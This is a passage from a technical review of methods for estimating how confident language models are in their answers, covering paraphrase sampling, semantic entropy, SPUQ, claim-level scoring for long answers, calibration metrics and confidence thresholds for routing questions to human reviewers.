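Wang and Zhang tested rewording only on questions the model answered in its own words. A method that compared the answers to one original question and four rewordings had an average AUROC of 0.776. Methods that resampled answers to the original question ranged from 0.761 to 0.783, so rewording was no clear improvement at this budget. A second rewording method had the lowest ECE of the eleven sampling-based methods, at 0.120, but its AUROC was only 0.756. Wang and Zhang had to convert many of these scores to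 probabilities, and they tuned the conversion on 50 questions, so the AUROC comparison is more reliable than the ECE comparison.

Another method, SteerConf, varies how cautious the prompt tells the model to be and combines the confidence the model states each time. On the multiple-choice questions, its ECE was 0.023 for DeepSeek and 0.254 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers suspect that the most cautious prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's stated confidence too much. Repetition can also overcorrect. On an easier set of questions about a conversation, GPT-5 mini was right about 95% of the time, and averaging its stated confidence over five runs raised its ECE from 0.010 to 0.108.

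None of the 24 methods reorders the options, but stated confidence depends on order too. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between an original machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models stated lower confidence and reasoned longer when the original came second.

A practitioner can easily combine the two approaches by running each rotation once, asking the model to reason and then state a probability for every option, and averaging the probabilities. A four-option question takes four runs, the same as a vote over rotations, and the stated probabilities can separate questions on which the votes tie. The practitioner should still record the votes, to check on labelled questions whether the stated probabilities rank the answers better than the votes do.

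## Why free-form answers are harder, and what can be done

A free-form question has no answer options to reorder. Someone who asks a model "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" can reword the question, change the template or ask again, but cannot use a balanced set of option orders to cancel a bias.

Combining the answers also takes judgement. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" mean the same thing, but a script that compares text will count them as three different answers. A person or a second model has to decide which answers match, and any mistake changes the confidence estimate.

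A bad paraphrase does more damage when the prompt lists no answer options. In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) asked a model where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. Machine translation into Japanese and back turned this into a question about "the goodly places", and the model answered "Mount of Olives". If the prompt had listed four German towns, the model would at least have had to choose one of them.

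Probabilities are harder to interpret too. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even if the model is equally sure of every word. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, while twelve give 0.28. The usual correction, length normalization, takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. But the mean can hide one doubtful word. If a sentence has eleven tokens at 0.99 and a year at 0.30, its geometric mean is 0.90, although the model probably has the year wrong.

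Finally, a long answer usually mixes true and false claims. A biography may give the right birthplace but the wrong university, and a single confidence score for the whole text doesn't show which claims to check.

### Six answers about Balfour's successor

The Balfour question comes from *Mapping from Meaning*. Suppose a model answers six paraphrases of it with "Henry Campbell-Bannerman", "Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman", "It was Campbell-Bannerman", "Campbell-Bannerman, in 1905", "H. H. Asquith" and "Herbert Asquith". The correct answer is Campbell-Bannerman. Asquith succeeded him in 1908.

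Exact matching finds six different answers. The top answer has a share of 1/6, or 0.17, and the entropy is $\ln 6 = 1.79$, the highest possible for six answers. (Entropies here use natural logarithms; multiplying by 1.44 converts them to bits.) Grouping by meaning leaves four answers for Campbell-Bannerman and two for Asquith. The top share is then 0.67, and the entropy is

$$-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.64$$

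The result depends heavily on how the judge groups the answers:

| How the judge groups the answers | Group sizes | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string is a separate answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 1.79 |
| By the person named | 4, 2 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| By person, but the answer with a date is separate | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| All together, because both men were Liberal leaders | 6 | 1.00 | 0 |

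The model gave the same six answers in every row, but it looks unsure if the judge separates answers too readily and certain if the judge merges them too readily. Even with a perfect judge, 0.67 is a rough estimate, because a vote share from six runs has a large sampling error.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known way to group answers by meaning. It is designed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when given the same prompt asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right mutation and sometimes a different one.

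The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Ask the same question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. **Measure.** Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and take the entropy.

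If $P(c)$ is the rescaled probability of group $c$, the result is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c), \qquad P(c) \propto \sum_{s \in c} P(s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the length-normalized probability of the string $s$. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length normalization has little theoretical justification. When a service hides probabilities, $P(c)$ is simply the share of answers in the group, as in the Balfour example. This discrete version performed about as well.

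In tests of six open models on five sets of questions, with answers about a sentence long, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the ungrouped strings. Grouping answers by meaning therefore helps a great deal, at least for these models, which date from 2023.

The judge still made mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the judge put them in separate groups and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. A practitioner can reduce such errors by asking the judge whether both answers would get the same mark on this question. Telling the model to reply with only a name or a date also helps, because it leaves fewer phrasings to compare.

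Semantic entropy gives one value for the whole question, not one for each answer. In the Balfour example, it is 0.64 whether the system returns Campbell-Bannerman or Asquith, while their group shares are 0.67 and 0.33. It is also not a probability, so using it as a confidence requires a conversion fitted on labelled questions. And it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### SPUQ

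Semantic entropy samples several answers to a single wording of the prompt, so it misses errors that depend on that wording. Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification, or *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also varies the prompt. The paper gives the example "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 answered no with 92% probability, although Jay-Z is much older. Given four paraphrases, it answered yes twice and no twice, each time with at least 83% probability.

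SPUQ keeps the answer $y_0$ to the original prompt $x_0$ and uses the altered prompts only to judge it. It runs $k$ altered prompts $x_1, \dots, x_k$, which may be paraphrases, copies with meaningless tokens or copies with a new system message, and can also change the sampling temperature. It then measures how similar each new answer $y_i$ is to the original one:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = s(x_0, x_i)$$

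Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ reduces the influence of prompts that differ a lot from the original. With equal weights and exact matching, the Jay-Z answer gets a confidence of 0.50.

For longer answers, a similarity measure is used to judge whether two answers agree, and it can be inaccurate. The one that worked best for Gao and colleagues was ROUGE-L, which is based on how many words two texts share in the same order. "Henry Campbell-Bannerman became Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour" and "Herbert Asquith became Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour" name different people but score 0.75, because six of the eight words match, counting the hyphenated name as one word. The first sentence scores only 0.22 against the bare answer "Campbell-Bannerman", which agrees with it.

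Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ halved ECE on average across five models and four sets of questions. Two of the sets were yes-or-no questions, where matching answers is trivial. For news summaries, ECE fell from 0.393 with plain resampling to 0.214 for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. Those are large improvements, but an ECE of about 0.21 is still poor calibration. Most of the improvement came from the first five altered prompts.

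Rewording doesn't explain all of SPUQ's improvement. When the researchers tuned SPUQ for GPT-4 on one question set, the settings selected in all five runs included a temperature above the original 0.7, and four of the five included paraphrasing. A higher temperature alone makes answers more varied and lowers an overconfident model's confidence score. The researchers also measured free-form accuracy by word overlap with a reference answer, so a confidence of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

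### What rewording adds to resampling

A free-form system usually samples its answers at random, so its vote shares reflect both sampling and wording. Yang and colleagues extended their theory of rewording to this case. Let $p$ be the model's underlying probability for the more likely of two answers. If sampling shifts the logit gap between them with spread $s_1$ and rewording shifts it with spread $s_2$, the expected vote share is approximately

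$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and both spreads equal to 1, this gives 0.57, so adding rewording to sampling moves the confidence closer to 0.5 than sampling alone does. The formula is a linear approximation that works only near 0.5.

The theory assumes two fixed answers, but a free-form question has no fixed set of answers. Yang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and expected the results to extend to open-ended text. Even on multiple choice, rewording did not reliably help once sampling was on. In six of their nine pairings of model and question set, none of the four degrees of rewording gave a better Brier score than resampling the original question.

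Kamoda and colleagues tested rewording on real free-form answers, though very short ones. They wrote 12,500 questions about facts such as where a person died, and made 29 automatic variants of each by swapping in synonyms, translating the question into another language and back, or deleting common words. The score of an answer $y$ was the sum of its probabilities over all 30 prompts, and its confidence was its share of the total:

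$$S(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{30} P(y \mid x_k), \qquad \text{confidence}(y) = \frac{S(y)}{\sum_{y'} S(y')}$$

Calibration improved in all four models for which it was plotted, mainly because the models made fewer confident errors. Accuracy rose in only three of seven models. On a question about Gadamer's burial place, the original prompt gave the right answer, Heidelberg, but the 30 prompts produced 18 different answers. Seven prompts gave "Erlangen, Germany" and only four gave Heidelberg, so the wrong answer was selected.

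When the researchers used better paraphrases, written by GPT-3, and dropped one type of fact that was hard to paraphrase, averaging raised accuracy in every T5 model except the largest. The method adds up probabilities only for identical strings, so it counts "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as competing answers. Kamoda and colleagues say it doesn't suit summaries or long answers, where two runs would rarely produce the same text.

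### Embedding variance and a fixed number of samples

*Mapping from Meaning* avoids sorting answers into strict groups. It turns each answer into a vector, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and measures how widely the vectors spread. Suppose a practitioner samples $n$ answers to each of $K$ wordings. Let $e_{ki}$ be the vector for answer $i$ to wording $k$, $\bar e_k$ the mean for that wording, and $\bar e$ the overall mean. The total variance splits exactly into two parts:

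$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}\lVert e_{ki}-\bar e\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}\lVert e_{ki}-\bar e_k\rVert^2}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\lVert \bar e_k-\bar e\rVert^2}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

This has the same form as the earlier entropy split. If each meaning had its own vector of length one, at right angles to the others, the total would be $1 - \sum_c P(c)^2$, the chance that two answers drawn at random with replacement differ in meaning. This chance is 0.44 for the grouped Balfour answers and 0.83 for six unrelated strings. Real vectors allow partial agreement, so an answer with a date can lie close to the same answer without one.

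The method still needs a way to measure how similar the answers are. In their experiments, the researchers derived the vectors from a graph of those similarities, so a poor measure would distort the variance too.

The next experiment tested how best to use a fixed number of samples. The models were GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both already old when the paper appeared in October 2025. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance, using 12 answers per question and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

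| Model and questions | 12 answers to one wording | 12 answers over several wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.874 (four wordings) |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 (six) |
| Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 (six) |
| Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 (six) |
| Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 (six) |
| Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 (six) |

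Spreading the samples over several wordings helped both chat-style models and barely changed the base model. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, six answers to six wordings scored 0.849, better than twelve answers to one wording. Paraphrasing didn't lower accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved AUROC but lowered accuracy.

The researchers describe these results as calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. The paper reports no ECE or Brier score, so it doesn't show that spreading samples over wordings produces better probabilities.

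Rewording also needs a good way to compare what answers mean. When the researchers used the entropy of exact strings on Natural Questions, AUROC stayed at about 0.54 no matter how they divided the samples.

Results for newer models are mixed. Two methods in Wang and Zhang's comparison, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, reworded the question. Both were unremarkable on average, but their ranking depended on the model. With GPT-5 mini, they had the highest AUROCs of the eleven sampling-based methods, 0.769 and 0.758 averaged over three question sets, while the best resampling method scored 0.750. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they came last, at 0.767 and 0.724, compared with 0.801 for the best method. Rewording may therefore be worthwhile for one model and harmful for another, which can be tested with a few hundred labelled questions.

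The same comparison suggests choosing a judge that checks whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Methods that did this generally ranked errors better than those that compared embeddings. Two answers that differ only in a date have similar embeddings, even though at most one can be right.

### Rewording a question or clarifying it

Unlike a paraphrase, a clarification deliberately makes the question more specific, so disagreement between answers has a different meaning.

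*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Who is the president of this country?" Each clarification names a different country, such as the United States. If a model gives a different answer to each clarified question and is certain every time, its uncertainty about the original question comes from the user not saying which country they mean, rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge.

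Their method asks a model to write the clarifications $C$, runs each clarified question, and splits the entropy of the averaged answers:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y; C)}_{\text{disagreement between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\, H(Y \mid C)}_{\text{mean entropy after clarifying}}$$

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier split of entropy over prompts, but disagreement between clarifications measures the ambiguity of the question, whereas disagreement between paraphrases is a fault in the model. The mean entropy that remains after clarification is closer to a measure of what the model doesn't know. If the question could refer to either of two equally likely countries, and the model is certain of a different answer for each, the disagreement is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ and the remaining entropy is zero.

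Hou and colleagues tested whether this disagreement identifies ambiguous questions, using GPT-3.5 to answer and GPT-4 to write the clarifications. On 200 questions that human annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when they used the annotators' clarifications instead of GPT-4's, so the main difficulty is thinking of the right clarifications. Some ambiguities in that set become apparent only after reading one or two Wikipedia pages.

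Rewording a question is easy to confuse with clarifying it. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" could be read loosely enough to allow Asquith as an answer, because he too held the office after Balfour. "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour?" excludes him. A paraphrasing model that makes this change has clarified the question when it was only asked to reword it, so the resulting disagreement between answers is weak evidence of what the answering model knows.

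A practitioner should therefore check for ambiguity before measuring confidence. If the clarified versions of the question have different answers, the system can ask the user which version they meant. Averaging the answers instead would give low confidence, which improving the model could not raise.

### Turning the answers into options

A practitioner can also create the missing list of options. The model first gives free-form answers to several wordings of the question. A judge groups the answers, a script writes one option per group, and the model answers the resulting multiple-choice question with the options in every rotation. For Balfour, the options would be Campbell-Bannerman and Asquith, and two more runs would put each name in both positions. Letter probabilities and permutation averaging then work as before.

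The judge's errors remain, though. If "Henry Campbell-Bannerman" and "Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman" both appear as options, they split the probability between them.

A worse problem arises when the right answer is not on the list. If the model's only candidates were Asquith and Lloyd George, rescaling would still make their probabilities sum to one, and Asquith might get 0.85. Reordering would remove any position preference, but the answer would still be wrong. Suppose the list includes the right answer for 80% of questions, and on those the model is well calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.9. It gets 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all questions right. If its average confidence is also 0.9 on the remaining questions, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points overall.

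One possible fix is to add the option "none of the other options". Wang and Zhang tested a similar method, which asked the model to state probabilities for several candidate answers and for "None of the above", all summing to one. Over three sets of free-form questions and four models, its average ECE was 0.141, compared with 0.235 when the model stated its confidence in a single answer. Averaging over five runs lowered these figures to 0.086 and 0.121.

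The improvement was largest where accuracy was lowest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the smallest Qwen3 model answered only about a quarter correctly, and its ECE fell from 0.643 to 0.198 in a single run. The extra option may not account for all of the improvement, because the method also makes the model compare candidates. These methods don't reorder their candidates, so the results support giving the model a way to reject the whole list but don't show what reordering would add.

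A related method, DiNCo, corrects a model's stated confidences when they conflict. If a model separately gives 0.9 confidence that Campbell-Bannerman came next and 0.8 that Asquith did, the two confidences can't both be right because they add up to more than 1. When the answers are clearly distinct and incompatible, DiNCo divides the first confidence by the sum, which gives 0.9/1.7, or 0.53. It then averages this with a measure of how consistent the model's sampled answers are.

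The conversion can also use only two options. In a baseline that Farquhar and colleagues used, the model sees its sampled answers and one proposed answer, then labels the proposed answer "True" or "False". The right answer doesn't have to be listed, because the model can reject the proposed one. The method's average AUROC was 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size.

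### Scoring long answers claim by claim

For a long answer, the practical unit is a single claim. A language model splits the answer into short statements that can each be true or false, and each one gets its own confidence. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways to do this. The simplest samples $m$ further answers to the same prompt and checks each claim $s$ against every complete answer $y_j$:

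$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ implies } s)$$

A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, supplies the probability. Suppose a model writes a biography of Campbell-Bannerman, and the practitioner samples five more biographies from it. The table shows how three claims might score if the judge were always certain and correct.

| Claim | Biographies that agree | Say nothing | Contradict | Score for implying | Score for not contradicting |
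|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He took office in 1905 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| He was born in Glasgow | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| He studied at Oxford | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second claim is true, but it gets a low score under the formula because three of the biographies don't mention his birthplace. Counting only contradictions avoids this, but would also give the highest score to an invented detail that no other biography mentions. Neither score is a calibrated probability until someone has checked it against claims labelled true or false.

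Farquhar and colleagues handle the problem of answers that omit a claim by asking about each claim directly. A model turns the claim into questions such as "Where was Campbell-Bannerman born?", the original model answers each question three times, and the researchers compute semantic entropy over those answers and the claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

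It also requires more computation. With 20 claims, one question each and three answers per question, it takes 60 extra runs, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Checking the claims against five complete biographies takes only five extra runs and 100 judgements by a small model. Bouchard and colleagues found that this simpler check matched or beat the more complex methods across several models and datasets, so it is the better one to try first. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring sentences, presumably because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

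Farquhar and colleagues draw all their samples from a single prompt. They suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method but don't test it. A practitioner could draw each of the five biographies from a different wording of the request, with no extra work beyond writing the paraphrases. The best direct evidence for altering prompts on longer text is still SPUQ's result on news summaries.

A single confidence score for a whole answer can mean either the expected share of true claims or the chance that every claim is true. Suppose the scores are calibrated, and nine claims have a confidence of 0.95 and one has 0.20. The expected share of true claims is 0.875, but the chance that all ten are true is only about 0.13 if the errors are independent. A reader who needs a reliable document cares about the second number, while an editor who will check the doubtful claims needs the separate scores.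 A system can also remove low-confidence claims before showing the answer, which Bouchard and colleagues found highly effective at making long answers more factual.

Calibration can also change within a single answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks whose correct content is known in advance, so each part of a response can be checked. With mean token probability as the confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Because a model builds on what it has already written, a wrong early statement can make later wrong ones look probable. Corrections that grouped confidences into bins and replaced each one with its bin's measured accuracy kept ECE much lower through most of the response, although it was high at the start. Labelled claims should therefore come from the whole length of an answer.

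Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. For example, "he resigned in 1908" may be separated from the sentence that names him. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) avoids a separate splitting step by training a model to write its claims explicitly.

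## Testing the confidence and using it to decide

Only labelled questions can show whether a method has improved a model's confidence on a particular task. A practitioner can run the test in five steps:

1. **Collect questions like those in use.** Sample them from real requests where possible, keep the users' own wording, and have someone check the answers. Published answer keys contain mistakes too: Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, judged a minority of the questions in GPQA ambiguous or mislabelled.
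2. **Split them at random into two parts.** Use one part to fit the temperature and make every other choice, such as the template or the number of variants, and use the other only for scoring. Keep all variants of a question in the same part. If labels are scarce, fit on each half and score on the other, as Liu and colleagues did for their position temperatures.
3. **Run the baselines alongside the method.** Give each its own fitted temperature.
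4. **Report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together.** Compute error bars by resampling whole questions, because ten runs of one question are not ten independent results.
5. **Repeat the test after any change to the model or its settings.** Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that in Qwen3-8B a high probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, and that it was wrong when reasoning was on.

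One result from Wang and Zhang shows why a single measure isn't enough. When they averaged GPT-5 mini's stated confidence over five runs on the easy conversation questions, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.73, which looks like progress. But the Brier score doubled, from 0.041 to 0.086, and ECE rose tenfold. (With only about 25 wrong answers in 500, the AUROC figures are rough.)

### Fair baselines

A method that runs several variants should beat both a single prompt with a fitted temperature and the unchanged prompt run the same number of times.

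Without the temperature baseline, a method gets credit for lowering confidence, which one fitted number can do without extra model calls. Hua and colleagues' paraphrases improved calibration, for example, but temperature scaling alone improved it more. For written answers, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) used a similar baseline in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, correcting the probability of a single answer with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers instead of one.

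Unless a method is compared with repeating the same prompt, gains from extra runs get attributed to the method. In Kozodoi and colleagues' comparison, resampling the same prompt gave half the accuracy gain of paraphrasing, so that half didn't come from rewording. Other methods lose their whole advantage in such a comparison. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), techniques that have a small model criticise and revise its own answers did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens.

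Varied prompts can pass this test. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 different proof-checking prompts with the best single prompt run 12 times. The varied set had higher balanced accuracy and gave more consistent verdicts, even though the researchers favored the repeated prompt by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results. But the varied prompts covered different aspects of a proof, so they differed far more than paraphrases do.

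*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) varied how it selected the worked examples in a prompt. Four selections ranked candidates clearly better than one selection run at four sampling temperatures in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the other four comparisons showed no clear difference. The four selections also beat four runs of a prompt without examples on six of seven datasets, but the examples themselves may explain part of that difference.

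Rerunning the same prompt is a useful baseline only if the output varies. If a model answers immediately and the service returns probabilities for the answer letters, reruns give nearly the same probabilities, so the fitted temperature is the better baseline. In either case, a method's total number of calls should include those that write and check its paraphrases.

### How much of an ECE is noise

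ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. Suppose a test has 500 answers in ten bins of 50, and in every bin the confidence and the true accuracy are both 0.7. The measured accuracy of one bin has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

The average distance from the truth is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.052. ECE averages these distances without letting positive and negative errors cancel, so the expected ECE is about 0.05. With 2,000 answers it would be 0.026, and with 5,000 it would be 0.016.

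The noise also depends on how the confidences are spread over the bins. If a model is right 95% of the time and all 500 answers fall in one bin, chance adds only about 0.008 to the measured ECE, which is how Wang and Zhang could measure an ECE of 0.010 with 500 questions.

Noise inflates the measured calibration error of good methods more than that of bad ones. In a bin where confidence is 20 points too high, chance makes the gap larger as often as smaller, so the average measured gap is about right. In a calibrated bin, the true gap is zero, so a chance deviation in either direction counts as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues confirmed by simulation that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. A small test therefore makes a real improvement look smaller than it is.

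The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of recalibrating the predictions of ten image classifiers. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while choosing by their alternative measure did so for seven. The alternative puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from one bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes to remedy the bias by fitting a correction on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the rest.

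Any version of ECE can be used to test for miscalibration by simulating outcomes from the model's confidences. For example, an answer with confidence 0.8 is marked right with probability 0.8. Repeating the simulation a thousand times and computing ECE each time gives the range expected from a calibrated model. If the real ECE falls within this range, the test has found no miscalibration. To choose between two methods, it is better to compare their Brier scores question by question, since the Brier score needs no bins.

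### Four failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign on labelled questions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an error under every variant | Nearly unanimous answers are wrong more often than their confidence implies | Replace agreement with the accuracy measured at that level of agreement |
| Averaging makes the model underconfident | Mean confidence is below accuracy | Refit the temperature on the averaged probabilities |
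| Paraphrases drift from the original meaning | The rewordings are less accurate than the original question | Reject more of them, or vary the template or option order instead |
| The temperature comes from easier questions | Confidence matched accuracy where the temperature was fitted, but exceeds it on the new questions | Refit on questions as hard as those in use |

Underconfidence is most likely when a model is already accurate and fairly well calibrated. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini answered more than 90% of Wang and Zhang's conversation questions correctly, and a few stray answers among the five runs probably made their averaged confidence too low.

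A temperature fitted on easy questions can leave a model overconfident on harder ones. Suppose a model gives most of its answers on an easy set a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. The fitted temperature will be close to 1, which barely changes the confidences. If the model still gives 0.95 on a harder set but is right only 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, which the results on the easy set didn't reveal. Across 12 open models, Xia and colleagues found that calibration error was higher where accuracy was lower, both for raw probabilities and after Platt scaling.

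*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) also found that temperatures fitted on a separate set of questions did not always suit the test questions. It therefore replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so that the correction could never raise confidence. This is a sensible precaution for a single prompt, but after averaging, the right temperature is often below 1, and the rule would leave the model underconfident.

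### How often consistent answers are wrong

Repeated errors are the most serious of the four failures, because extra variants can't reveal them. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how common these errors are in two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets and changed them in up to ten ways, including reordering the options, paraphrasing the question and translating it. They used three variants of each kind of change and scored the agreement among the model's answers from 0 to 1.

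Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement score of at least 0.8. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Agreement by chance can't explain this. On the dataset that asks for a calculated number and lists no options, 83% of the errors were consistent. (One kind of change negated the question, which also changes the right answer, but no single kind accounts for the result.)

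Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 barely reduced consistent errors, which fell from 5.24% to 5.05% of all results. This is partly because four answers can agree in only a few different ways and most of the consistent errors were already unanimous.

Ding studied harder questions with older models. In a graduate course, 53 participants ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of their assigned questions. Ding later ran three Claude models 10 times on each of 48 questions. In the table, high agreement means a score of at least 0.8 in the first row and at least 80% of runs giving the same answer in the other rows.

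| Model and questions | Wrong, all questions | Share with high agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 8.7% | 90% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason, GPQA | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPQA | 42% | 88% | 36% |

Keeping only the answers with high agreement lowered the error rate every time, but often not by much. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the two smaller GPT models did, but their agreement was the least informative. Discarding its low-agreement answers, almost a quarter of the total, cut the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The course participants did not record the exact model versions, but when Ding repeated the comparison with a known version, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model and no more accurate.

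Some of this agreement comes from position preference, because a model that favors a particular letter tends to keep favoring it when the question is rerun with the options in the same order. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Reordering would therefore have exposed some errors that rerunning the same order did not.

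Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model on GPQA. The models made fewer errors when they reasoned, but the errors they did make were harder to detect by checking whether answers agreed.

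Semantic entropy also fails to detect errors that the model repeats consistently. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which it detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. On errors that the model repeated in all 15 samples, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Repeated errors have zero entropy, while some correct answers vary a little, so the errors look more reliable.

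A second model is of limited help because models share mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found 159 items on which both models were consistently wrong, compared with the 45 expected if the models failed independently. In Ding's smaller test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 14 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on ten.

Labelled questions can correct the average confidence even though they can't show which answers are wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' data, answers with high agreement were right 94% of the time, so 94% is a reasonable confidence for such an answer to a similar question, even if every variant agreed.

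### When to pass a question to a person

A system can answer questions when its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Developers can choose the confidence threshold by sorting labelled answers by confidence and calculating the error rate above each possible threshold. In this invented example, a model gets 146 of 1,000 labelled questions wrong.

| Threshold | Answered automatically (coverage) | Errors among those | Error rate | Error rate in the newly added band |
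|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 22 | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 46 | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 91 | 10.1% | 30.0% |
| None | 100% | 146 | 14.6% | 55.0% |

For a maximum error rate of 5%, the lowest threshold in the table that works is 0.90, and people check 40% of the questions. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) condenses such a table into one figure, the share of questions a system can answer, starting with the most confident, before the error rate passes 5%. This figure depends only on how well the confidence ranks the answers, so temperature scaling a single prompt's confidence won't improve a poor result if the order stays the same.

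The last column matters more when errors and checks have known costs. Let a wrong answer cost $c$ and a check by a person cost $r$, and assume the person is always right. Checking an answer with confidence $p$ is worthwhile when the expected cost of accepting it is higher:

$$(1-p)\,c > r \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{c}$$

If an error costs £30 and a check costs £3, the threshold is 0.90. In the example, accepting an answer with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 would cost £4.80 on average, more than the check, even though the error rate for all answers above 0.80 is only 6.1%. Unlike the error-rate limit, this rule uses the confidence as a probability, so it works only if the confidence is calibrated.

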